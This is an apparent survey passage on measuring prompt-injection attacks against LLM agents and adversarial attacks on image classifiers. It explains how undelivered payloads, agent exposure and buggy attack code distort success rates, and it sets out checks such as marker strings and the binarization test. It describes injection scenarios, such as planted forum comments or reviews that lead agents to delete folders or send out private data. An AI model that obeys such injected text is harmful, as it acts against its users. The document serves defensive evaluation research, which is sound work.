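Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found errors like those counted against the defence in Shaw's benchmark. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks, some payloads replaced information that the user's task needed, such as the amounts on a bill. The agent then failed the task even if it ignored the attack. After they fixed these payloads and relaxed some overly strict checks, GPT-4o's task completion under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.

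Undelivered attacks can also make ASB understate the danger. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, accidentally ran ASB with a message format that two of their models did not accept. The chat templates rejected all 400 requests in each of four runs, so the models received nothing, and ASB reported an ASR of 0% each time. Unlike in Shaw's benchmark, the agent did no normal work that the scorer could mistake for an attack, so *b* was zero.

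A partial failure was harder to see. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that puts markers around the user's request and tells the agent to follow only the instruction inside them. With the defence, Mistral-Nemo-12B's template rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without it. ASB scored the rejected cases as failed attacks and reported an ASR of 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without, so the defence seemed to make no difference. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the ASR was 35.6% with the defence and 30.3% without it. The defence had apparently made the agent more vulnerable, but counting rejected cases as failed attacks hid the increase. With about 83% of attacks delivered and no false successes, the dilution formula reduces 35.6% to roughly 30%, which is close to the reported ASR.

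*GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of threats to agents, likewise says a delivery failure or a timeout is not enough evidence that an agent resisted. Bounite and Iklassov propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing. They report the share of inconclusive runs next to every ASR because the remaining cases may not represent the full set.

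## Agents that never reach the injected text

In Shaw's benchmark, the harness lost most of the payloads before the agent started work. A payload can also be in the right file or web page and have no effect because the agent takes another route, finishes early or lacks the skill to reach it. Exposure means that the attacker's text enters the model's context during a run. Without exposure, the tester can't learn from a failed attack how the model would have responded to the text.

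An agent can miss a payload because the test is faulty or because the task doesn't require reading it. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a product review, and a user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest kettle. If the agent compares prices and buys one without opening the reviews, the attack would also fail against real users who make this request. If the agent misses the review because the harness stopped it after ten steps, or because it can't operate the test's copy of the shop, the attack might still work on the real product. Even in the first case, the agent could encounter the instruction if the attacker moved it to the product's title or a user asked for the best-reviewed kettle.

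### How exposure falls later in a task

Rashidi's experiment, the earlier example of dilution, covered five positions for the payload. Each of the 20 tasks had an expected sequence of three tools. The payload sat in the output of one of these, or of a fourth or fifth call that no task needed. These are the results for the agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Payload's position | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Share followed, if reached | ASR | ASR if that share had stayed at 67% |
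|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 67% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 10% | 23% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The last column shows the effect of exposure alone. The ASR fell by 50 percentage points between positions 1 and 3, and lost exposure accounts for about 37 of them. Exposure did not change between positions 2 and 3, and the fall there comes from just two runs.

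The agent usually missed later payloads because it already had an answer. When a user asked about the week's meetings, it looked at the calendar and replied without calling the contacts tool, which held the payload. Changing the limit on turns from five to three or seven made almost no difference. File tasks were different because the agent had to find a file before opening it. Payloads in the second tool succeeded on three of the four file tasks, compared with two of four for payloads in the first tool. Exposure therefore depends on whether the task needs the tool that holds the payload, which the tool's place in the sequence only roughly predicts.

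Rashidi acknowledges that the zeros at positions 4 and 5 come partly from the test's design. No task required a fourth tool call, so these results provide little evidence about agents that do longer tasks.

Rashidi suggests that the model may also resist later payloads better because it has already read several ordinary tool results. At positions 3 to 5, the agent followed 2 of the 12 payloads it reached, compared with 12 of 18 at position 1. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but the runs that reached those later positions may have involved different kinds of task.

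The count of reached payloads is also uncertain. Rashidi generally assumed that an agent had reached the payload if it made at least as many tool calls as the payload's position, so an agent that called the first tool three times would count as having reached position 3. In five combinations of task and position, a bug also replaced the tool carrying the payload with a clean version. The bug affected tools that take actions, such as sending an email, which nearly always come third in the expected sequences. Rashidi writes that the reported numbers reflect corrected data, but also that the results for these five combinations reflect undelivered payloads. If the step count marked any of them as reached, some of the apparent resistance at position 3 came from payloads that were never delivered.

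Rashidi also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an ASR of zero at every position. With the payload in the first tool, Haiku called no tools in 9 of 20 runs, including all four deletion tasks, where it turned down the user's request or suggested doing the work by hand. In the other 11 runs it used tools and did not follow the payload. Rashidi predicts that Haiku's ASR would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it always had to use tools. The 11 runs are evidence against this, since a model that followed two-thirds of payloads would have less than one chance in 100,000 of ignoring 11 in a row. However, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 24% after 11 failed attacks, compared with 14% if all 20 runs had used tools and the attacks had failed.

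### The same agents from two starting points

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, measured what happens when agents no longer have to find the injection themselves. They tested computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. Each of the benchmark's 864 cases pairs an ordinary task, such as installing software with advice from a forum, with an attacker's goal, such as deleting a system folder. The attacker can only write where a site's users normally can, such as in a forum comment or chat message.

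In early trials for *RedTeamCUA* (2026), GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the injection. The main tests therefore use a mode called Decoupled Eval, in which a script opens that page before the agent takes over. The project's web page warns that failing to reach an injection does not imply robustness to it.

In a second mode, End2End, the agent starts at the beginning of the task. Liao and colleagues used this mode on 50 cases, chosen because their attacks had succeeded most often in Decoupled Eval. Newer agents have since superseded all the agents in the tables below. The last four columns break down the attacks that failed in End2End.

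| Agent | ASR, starting at the injection | ASR, starting at the beginning | Never reached it | Ignored it | Did not finish | Stopped by a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% | 4 | 6 | 2 | 33 |
| Operator, checks ignored | 94% | 42% | 11 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Operator was an OpenAI agent that paused when it detected a possible injection or needed approval for an important action. The second row is for a simulated careless user who lets it continue every time.

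Liao and colleagues attribute the gap between the modes largely to the agents' limited skill. Their breakdown supports this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 22 of the 25 failed attacks either never reached the agent or ended with the harmful task unfinished. The explanation fits Operator less well. With the checks ignored, Operator disregarded the injection in 16 of 29 failures, and with the checks active, they accounted for 33 of 45 failures.

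The comparison is also biased towards the higher figures. In Decoupled Eval, a case normally ran three times and counted as a success if any run succeeded, whereas the End2End breakdown lists one outcome per case. Choosing cases for their high success rates adds to the bias, because some of those successes will have been lucky. The step limits also differed, at 10 in Decoupled Eval and 50 in End2End.

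Exposure also changes how successive models compare. The next table covers Anthropic's agents, all starting at the beginning of the task. The last column excludes cases where the agent never reached the injection.

| Agent | Reached the injection | ASR over all cases | ASR over reached cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 50% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 48% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 60% | 60% |
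| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 50% |

Sonnet 4.5 looks more vulnerable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet over all cases but less vulnerable over the cases each agent reached, so better navigation can explain the whole apparent increase. This comparison is rough because ten of Sonnet 4.5's runs ended abruptly and its listed outcomes add up to 47 instead of 50. Poor navigation had protected the earlier agents, but Opus 4.6 reached every injection and recognised half of them as attacks.

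### Attempting an attack and completing it

An agent may also read an injection, try to obey it and fail. Liao and colleagues therefore report both a success rate, based on a script that checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and an attempt rate, based on GPT-4o's judgment from the record of the run of whether the agent tried to achieve it.

Over the full benchmark in Decoupled Eval, the agent based on GPT-4o attempted 92.45% of the attacks and completed 66.19%. Operator, with its checks active, attempted 14.06% and completed 7.57%. The gap between attempts and completions was widest for file theft, which takes several steps. On the forum and the file-sharing site, no agent completed a theft, but attempt rates ranged from 8% to 88%. Someone who saw only the success rate could easily conclude that these agents protected private files.

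The ten-step limit may have cut some thefts short, so the zeros may partly reflect the harness. The injected text may also mislead the judge, which would make the attempt rate unreliable. Liao and colleagues raise this objection to another benchmark that uses a language model to score attacks, and it applies to their attempt rate too.

### Two success rates from the same runs

MetaPI, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. It examines a run with no attack, picks a piece of outside text the agent read, and tunes a payload for that position. The agent then restarts the task with a defence switched on, and a wrapper around the tools inserts the payload the first time the chosen text appears. If the agent takes a different path in this run, the text may never appear, and the payload would then never be inserted.

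Wang and colleagues report two rates:

$$\text{net ASR} = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \text{effective ASR} = \frac{S}{N-U}$$

*N* is the number of attacks, *S* the number that succeed, and *U* the number whose position the agent is confirmed never to have reached. Both denominators include attacks whose payload a defence deleted after the agent reached the position, runs with technical failures, and runs where it is unknown whether the agent reached the position. If there are no false successes, effective ASR estimates the dilution formula's *p*, the success rate among delivered attacks.

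The VitaBench evaluation, which tests customer-service agents, included 85 attacks and seven defences. The table shows the five defences with the lowest net ASR, with their rank among the seven in brackets.

| Defence | Successes | Never reached | Net ASR | Effective ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 10 | 57 | 11.8% (1st) | 35.7% (5th) |
| DRIFT | 16 | 9 | 18.8% (2nd) | 21.1% (2nd) |
| Spotlighting | 17 | 2 | 20.0% (3rd) | 20.5% (1st) |
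| Sandwiching | 21 | 2 | 24.7% (4th) | 25.3% (3rd) |
| MELON | 22 | 2 | 25.9% (5th) | 26.5% (4th) |
| No defence | 39 | 2 | 45.9% | 47.0% |

Meta-SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions in outside material. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text and tells the agent to treat it as data. To compare the two:

1. Over all 85 attacks, Meta-SecAlign's 10 successes give 11.8% and spotlighting's 17 give 20.0%. Meta-SecAlign looks safer.
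2. Meta-SecAlign's agent never reached 57 of the positions, which leaves 28. Spotlighting's never reached 2, which leaves 83.
3. Over the remaining attacks, the rates are 10/28, or 35.7%, and 17/83, or 20.5%. Spotlighting looks safer.

If Meta-SecAlign's agent had reached 83 positions and obeyed at the same rate, its net ASR would have been about 35%. But with only 28 attacks, the 95% interval around its effective ASR runs from 21% to 54%, so the second ranking is uncertain.

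Weak general ability probably explains many of the missed positions. Meta-SecAlign ran on a small Llama model, while the other defences used DeepSeek V4 Flash. With no attack, it scored 13.6% on the ordinary tasks, compared with 96.0% for the undefended agent. Its net ASR really is low, but few companies would use a customer-service agent that fails most of its tasks.

The definition of *U* can also affect the comparison, because unknown cases count as reached. PromptArmor, a defence that deletes suspicious passages, had no confirmed misses on any of the three benchmarks, while the undefended agent had 7, 2 and 7. PromptArmor's agent may have reached every position, but missing records would also produce a zero. On AppWorld, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, PromptArmor and MELON each let through 17 of 48 attacks, a net ASR of 35.4%. PromptArmor's effective ASR was also 35.4%, but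 MELON's was 44.7%, and this difference may come partly from record-keeping.

An agent can also reach an injection position without reading the payload. CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program before reading any outside material, had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on AppWorld, where its agent reached 20 positions. Wang and colleagues warn that CaMeL may have read a structured copy of the tool's output that did not contain the payload. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, CaMeL's agent reached none of the 45 positions and completed no ordinary tasks. Its net ASR there is 0%, and its effective ASR is undefined because the denominator is zero.

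MetaPI's software also computes a third rate, which excludes every attack without a valid verdict. An ASR is hard to interpret without its denominator. For the undefended agent on Terminal-Bench, 20 successes are 44.4% of all 45 attacks, 52.6% of the 38 not confirmed as missed, and 66.7% of the 30 that the software could score.

### Tracking a marker string

A tester can measure exposure more directly by putting a unique string in the payload and searching the run's records for it. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, did this in 950 runs, including 256 text runs without an attack. Each marker consisted of "SECRET-" and eight further characters. In the tests with two agents, the first reads a document and saves a summary to a shared memory, and the second reads the summary and sends a report. Wang recorded how far the marker got:

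1. **Exposed:** it appears in the result of any tool call.
2. **Persisted:** the first agent writes it to the shared memory.
3. **Relayed:** the second agent reads it there.
4. **Executed:** it appears in an outgoing action, such as a report sent to the attacker.

Attacks with the same ASR can have different results at individual stages. The table shows results for visible instructions added to a PDF. The same model played both agents, and each row covers only three runs.

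| Model | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5-mini never called the tool that reads PDFs in any of its PDF runs. Wang suspects either a loss of ability or an incompatible tool format, and excluded the model from further analysis of these tests. Haiku read the document but left the marker out of its summary. GPT-4o-mini passed the marker on, but the second agent did not carry out the attack.

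Wang reports 100% exposure for all models and concludes that they differ only in what happens after exposure. This is true of the text runs but not of GPT-5-mini's PDF runs. The paper also counts 764 attacked text runs, but 256 of those had no attack, so the correct number is 508. The 100% exposure is largely due to the tasks, which were all of one kind and led the agent straight to the payload. Rashidi's tasks often allowed the agent to stop before it reached the payload.

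A marker string shows where the injected text went, but the instruction around it may have changed. GPT-4o-mini's summary may have kept the marker but weakened the instruction. When DeepSeek's model wrote the summary instead, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attack as the second agent in all three runs. A summary could also drop the marker but keep the instruction, and the log would then wrongly show that the attack had stopped there. An agent could also quote the marker while refusing, which would count as a success, but Wang checked 22 successful text runs by hand and found no such case.

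### Counting attacks that arrived and failed

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* counts explicit refusals separately from attacks that arrived but had no recorded effect. The second category makes up 21.6% of the 14,560 runs. The paper's main results table, however, combines all unsuccessful runs in one row, "Failure / not reached", with 92.4% of the total. Those two categories account for all but 2.4 percentage points of that figure, and the remainder presumably includes the runs in which nothing arrived. From the combined row alone, a reader could not tell whether the agent had resisted nearly all the attacks or had never seen them.

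The study tested instructions hidden in invisible Unicode characters. When the harness supplied the material as plain text, none of 455 attacks succeeded. When it built a real file and extracted the text from it, 116 of 455 (25.5%) succeeded. According to the paper, using plain text can remove the parsing step that determines whether the payload reaches the model. The plain-text attacks may therefore have failed because the model never received the hidden instructions. Counting delivered attacks separately for this channel would help show whether that happened.

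### Whether to count attacks that never arrived

To compare how well two models resist injected text, a tester should leave out the attacks that neither model read. Otherwise, a model that navigates poorly gets credit for resisting text it never reached, and a successor that navigates better loses that credit.

A tester estimating the risk of a whole system should include runs in which the agent never reaches the injected text, because some defences work by limiting what the agent reads. Suppose one agent may open only a company's own documents. It reads 5 of 100 injections and obeys 3, so its net ASR is 3% and its effective ASR, which counts only the injections it read, is 60%. Another agent reads all 100 and obeys 20, so both of its rates are 20%. The restricted agent is safer against these attacks, although it is more likely to obey an injection it reads. If attackers find a way to plant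 text in the company's documents, it may become the more dangerous one.

The net rate can understate the risk because real attackers choose where to put their text. MetaPI takes its injection positions from a run that may go differently with another agent or defence. An attacker who knows which defence is in use could study the defended agent and put the payload on a page it always opens.

The effective rate has the same limitation as *p* in the dilution formula, because it describes only the attacks that reached the agent. It also covers a different set of attacks for each defence, with 28 for Meta-SecAlign and 83 for spotlighting, for example. Comparing two defences only on the attacks that reached the agent under both, as Bounite and Iklassov did with their 320 shared cases, avoids the second problem.

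Testers can also choose tasks that lead the agent to the payload. In one *GreyZone* scenario, the attacker posts a product review and the user asks the agent to inspect the reviews. AgentDojo has a test for whether an injection is reachable. Choosing tasks this way gives a clearer measure of resistance, but the results apply only to users whose requests lead to the planted text. To estimate the risk across all users, the tester also needs to know how common those requests are. If one request in ten takes a shopping agent to a poisoned review, and the agent obeys 40% of the time, the attack succeeds on 4% of all requests.

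## Checks that tell a failed attack from a robust model

A record of what an agent read can show that an injection never arrived, but not whether a delivered attack could have worked. A tester who measures a low attack success rate (ASR) needs evidence on both points and should also check that the results are consistent with each other. Most of the checks below come from research on image classifiers, but many also suit language models.

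### Did the attack arrive intact?

For a classifier, the tester can save each finished image and compare it with the original. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, recommend using two separate programs. One runs the attack and saves the images to disk. The other loads the files and only runs the original defence on them, so it doesn't inherit errors from the attack code. A few extra lines in the second program can measure the perturbation:

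```
change    = largest absolute difference between saved and original pixels
unchanged = (change == 0)
too_large = (change > epsilon)
```

An image that has been changed too much doesn't count as an adversarial example. Unchanged images can be normal, because some attacks skip images that the classifier already mislabels, and AutoAttack returns the original when it fails. But if most of the correctly classified images are unchanged, the attack either never tried to change them or tried and found no adversarial examples. The comparison must use the images as the classifier receives them, after any rounding and resizing.

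For a language model, the tester can compare the token IDs of the whole input with those of the same request without an attack. For an agent, the tester can compare everything that entered the model's context. The two runs may take different paths, so searching for a marker string is often easier than comparing whole transcripts. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a later implementation of the AgentDojo benchmark, has a setting that runs the tasks without injections.

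The tester should also read some of the delivered text. The standard payload in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a message that addresses the model and claims to come from the user. With the generic names "the model" and "the user", its ASR on GPT-4o was 45.8%. The ASR fell to 23.7% when the message addressed GPT-4o as Claude, and to 23.2% when it gave the wrong name for the user. A harness that fills in the wrong name would therefore deliver every payload but lose about half of the successes.

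AgentDojo can also avoid placing payloads where the agent has no reason to look. Each user task comes with a reference solution, a list of the tool calls that solve it. The function `get_injection_candidates` returns only the payload locations that appear in the outputs of the tools in this list. If a user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May, for example, the solution needs the calendar, so the attack can go in a calendar entry but not in an unrelated email.

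Debenedetti and colleagues also run the reference solutions to confirm that they pass the benchmark's scoring checks. They count it as an error in the benchmark if a model can solve a task without seeing the injection. Even in a task that passes this check, an agent may miss the injection by finding a shortcut or giving up early, so the tester also needs to log whether the agent saw it in each run.

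These precautions did not catch every fault. Bhagwatkar and colleagues later found payloads that overwrote information the user's task needed, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* fixed bugs in the task suites.

### Can the attack succeed at all?

A positive control is a case on which a working attack must succeed. A simple one for an agent is to ask it directly to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo does this by running each attacker's goal as an ordinary user task. If the agent fails even then, an ASR of zero is weak evidence that it resists injections.

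In one of AgentDojo's travel attacks, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to an outsider. GPT-4o never completed both parts, but it often completed one, so its failure doesn't show that it resisted the attack. Weak models can also look safe because they aren't capable enough to carry out an attack. Command R+ had an attack success rate of only 0.95%, but it solved just 25% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

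Asking an agent directly to do the attacker's task tests whether it can do the task, but not whether the payload reaches it. To test both, a tester could instruct the agent to obey everything it reads in tool outputs, then run the full benchmark. If the attacks still rarely succeed, the harness is probably failing to deliver payloads or to recognise successes.

For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues suggest several controls:

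- **Remove the defence** and attack the network without it. If the designers also added parts for reasons other than security, the tester should try leaving those in. If the attack still fails, one of these parts may be disabling it.
- **Fix the randomness.** If a defence makes random choices, the tester uses the same choices every time. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate falls.
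- **Attack a model that is known to be weak.** This is particularly useful for a new attack, which may not work on any model.
- **Remove the limit on ε.** The attack should then succeed every time.

Attacking an undefended network exposes many coding errors, but it can't reveal gradient masking caused by the defence. For example, the original attack on defensive distillation easily fooled undefended networks.

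An attack with unlimited ε is more informative because the defence stays in place. If the tester sets a large fixed limit instead, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.2 per pixel makes most images unrecognisable, and at 0.5 no classifier can beat guessing. But an attack may find a huge perturbation and still miss the small ones that matter. To check for this, the tester needs a weakness within the usual ε.

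### The binarization test

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues' binarization test plants such a weakness in the defended network. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Make many random variations of the image. Some, the "inner" images, lie well within ε of the original. Others, the "boundary" images, lie exactly at ε.
2. Run all of them through the defended network, but stop before the last layer and save the results.
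3. Train a new last layer to label each image "inner" or "boundary". The original counts as an inner image. If the new layer labels all of the images correctly, every boundary image is an adversarial example for the original.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have a similar range to those of the real defence.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image, and record whether it finds an image labelled "boundary".

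The score is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The test leaves everything before the last layer unchanged, so anything there that hampers the attack on the real defence is likely to hamper it in the test too. Step 4 rescales the logits because very large or very small ones can also make an attack fail, as they did with defensive distillation.

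The test is useless if the planted weakness is too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try random perturbations, about one for each time the attack queries the network. If 1% of the allowed perturbations work, 20 random tries will find one 18% of the time, and 200 tries will find one 87% of the time. A 200-step attack that scored 0.87 would then be no better than random guessing.

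A tester can make the test harder by training on more inner images or by moving the dividing line closer to the boundary images. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't score near-perfectly on any version, or if random perturbations do almost as well, the attack fails the test.

They demonstrate the effect on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, which kept 32.32% accuracy under its original attack, 8.16% under APGD, and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, the original attack and APGD scored lower, while FAB kept a perfect score.

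Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack may fail because it ignores the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues run two tests on these defences, and a good attack passes both. In the first, the planted images are ones the detector accepts. In the second, the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects.

### What the binarization test found

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. The original attacks on eleven of them failed the test, including those on thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two.

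One was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04 because of a bug involving the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale signals using averages from the data. These averages should stay fixed during testing, but the evaluation code kept updating them, so the network changed during the attack. Keeping the averages fixed and raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 gave the attack a perfect score and reduced the robust accuracy to 1% or less.

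The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The attack used to evaluate it targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

The binarization test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack tried to move the network away from its own prediction instead of the correct label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this error because its new classifier always labels the unperturbed input correctly. In the other, by Zhang and Wang, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test hard enough.

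They also tested an improved attack for each of the thirteen defences, and nine of these attacks passed. The other four greatly lowered the defences' accuracy but still failed, perhaps because even stronger attacks exist. Failing the test is therefore a reason to distrust a high robust accuracy, but it doesn't invalidate the adversarial images the attack found. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the study doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound one.

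### Do the results behave sensibly?

A reader can often spot a broken attack from the published results alone. Most of the tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al.) compare a stronger attacker with a weaker one. The stronger attacker has every option the weaker one has, so it should do at least as well.

| Comparison | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps or one | Many steps do better | The attack can correct its course |
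| Twice as many steps | Little change | A working search should already have levelled off |
| Larger or smaller ε | Larger ε gives lower accuracy | Every smaller perturbation is still allowed |
| Full access or queries only | Full access does better | The attacker can use gradients as well as queries |
| Gradient search or random noise | The search does better | Noise has no direction |

If doubling the number of steps makes the attack much stronger, the original attack stopped too early. If it makes the attack weaker, the program may be finding adversarial images and then discarding them, as the PGD code that returned only the last image did.

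Mahmood and colleagues found the third problem in their tests of ballot scanners. On one network, VGG-16, the APGD attack did not get steadily stronger as ε increased. An image that fools the network at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the attack must have missed images that would have worked. In Sabre's results, PGD with 100 steps left accuracy higher than a single step did, which is the reverse of what the first comparison should show.

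Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image. Suppose a gradient-based attack breaks 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 50. These success rates look normal, but if the gradient-based attack missed 20 of the 50 images that the gradient-free attack broke, the gradient-based attack has a problem. Together the two attacks break 80 images, so robust accuracy is at most 20%, not the 40% measured with the gradient-based attack alone.

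They also give rough figures for how much computation these tests require. For colour photographs at ε = 8/255, attacks with full access to the model generally stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one published case needed a million steps. Attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. For random-noise attacks, they recommend trying a few hundred thousand perturbations on each of about 100 images.

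Small reversals can be due to chance, especially if the defence is randomised. Query-only attacks also tend to fail on randomised defences, so the comparison with them did not reveal the faulty attack on DiffPure.

Testers can also compare their results with earlier ones. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* notes that the Sabre paper reported 30% accuracy for adversarial training, an older method, on MNIST at ε = 0.3, when the true figure is above 90%. A large error on a well-studied method is a reason to doubt the other results in the same table.

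GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo contain a similar discrepancy. In the Inspect Evals version, the model completed about 69% of the ordinary tasks, as in the original, but the ASR was 31.4% instead of 47.7%. The new version's office suite has 14 attacker goals instead of 6, which adds 320 cases. If the old cases kept their success rate, almost none of the new ones could have succeeded, so other changes probably contributed, such as corrected tasks or different agent code. A delivery fault or a wrong name in the payload could also lower the ASR, so the gap needs investigating.

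Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically. They call it "neither necessary nor sufficient", because an ineffective defence could meet every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, does not meet them all.

### Checks that run automatically

AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of APGD with different losses, and the third is FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output, so it can succeed when the gradients are useless. In the tests in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, some of the four failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

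AutoAttack's developers added automatic warnings in September 2021 for cases in which its standard attacks may be unsuitable or too weak, according to a copy of the software's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The warnings appear when outputs vary between identical runs, when gradients are exactly zero, or when a defence runs an optimisation while classifying. Another warning appears if Square Attack, which only queries the model, breaks images that the gradient attacks could not break with full access. Pintor and colleagues' six indicators of attack failure provide similar warnings for other gradient attacks.

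*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a newer program that screens models before running compute-intensive attacks. One check measures how well the network's internal features separate the classes and runs about 30 times faster than PGD. Another looks for signs of gradient masking. The program then runs a selection from more than 50 attacks and reports the worst result over several kinds of perturbation, such as rotations and changes to individual pixels.

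Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the screening flagged did have masking, so about one alarm in twelve was false. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed. The quick measure also ranked about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack. It can therefore save time, but if AutoAttack overestimates a model's robustness, agreeing with it is no advantage. The measure's original study covered only convolutional networks.

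### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and its first critique

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and gives them to a network together. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax. In the released code, CrossMax uses each label's third-highest score across the layers, so that one or two fooled layers can't easily determine the answer.

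When Zhang and colleagues applied the binarization test, the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time, even though the defence had seemed to pass another important control. In that control, an attack with no limit on ε started from a blank image, aimed for "cat" and produced cat-like features, which suggested that the attack could follow the network's gradients. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the defence's random choices fixed.

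They then strengthened the attack in stages, using 100 images from each dataset and ε = 8/255. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, with images built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
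| The same, averaging over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while generating the adversarial images. The attack improved even though the images were optimized against a different model from the one they were tested on, which is strong evidence that CrossMax was masking the gradients.

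These figures correct an earlier version of the critique, which had a bug that let the attack exceed its limit. Each stage of the attack measured its perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. With a limit of 8, the first stage could raise a pixel from 100 to 108, the second to 116, and the tenth to 180.

Fort (2025) discovered the error and, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports perturbations of up to 160/255, 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues instead describe them as ten times too large. A limit of 160/255 is above 0.5, so even a perfect defence would fail.

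Positive controls would not have exposed this bug, because an attack passes them more easily when its perturbations are larger. Measuring the saved images would have exposed it immediately. Zhang and colleagues now use the two-program method for this reason.

Fort argues that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when the attack stays within its limit, and that the resulting perturbations often look meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues combined their two best attacks and reported remaining accuracy of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. They also point out that perturbations against an earlier defence, ME-Net, looked meaningful even though it had little robustness. Fort was right about the bug and that some robustness may remain, but the critique's main conclusion, that the original evaluation had greatly overstated the defence's robustness, still held after the correction.

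### Which check would have caught which fault?

The table applies the checks to cases from this section and the previous ones. Researchers ran the binarization test on each defence it is listed for. Some of the other entries are inferences from how the fault works.

| Case | Fault | Would catch it | Could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | Images built on an ordinary network | Attack on an undefended network |
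| Thermometer encoding | No useful gradient | Binarization test | Attack on an undefended network |
| Sabre, first release | Misleading gradient | Many steps compared with one | Attack on an undefended network |
| Torchattacks' APGD | Search stopped at once on batches | Attack on an undefended network | The same control with one image at a time |
| PGD in four libraries | Returned the last image, not the best | Saving the best image | Attack on an undefended network |
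| DiffPure | Inaccurate gradient | A second way of computing the gradient | Query-only attacks |
| GCG on Llama 2 | Missing whitespace token | Token numbers of a normal reply | Reading the printed text |
| Shaw's audited benchmark | 39 of 43 payloads missing | Log of the model's context | Looking for a suspiciously low ASR |
| Meta-SecAlign in MetaPI | Agent missed most payload positions | Log of exposure | Checking that a payload exists |
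| Sarkar and colleagues' defence | Network changed during the attack | Binarization test | Checking the size of the perturbation |
| Sen and colleagues' defence | Attack corrected some mistakes | Comparing answers image by image | Binarization test |
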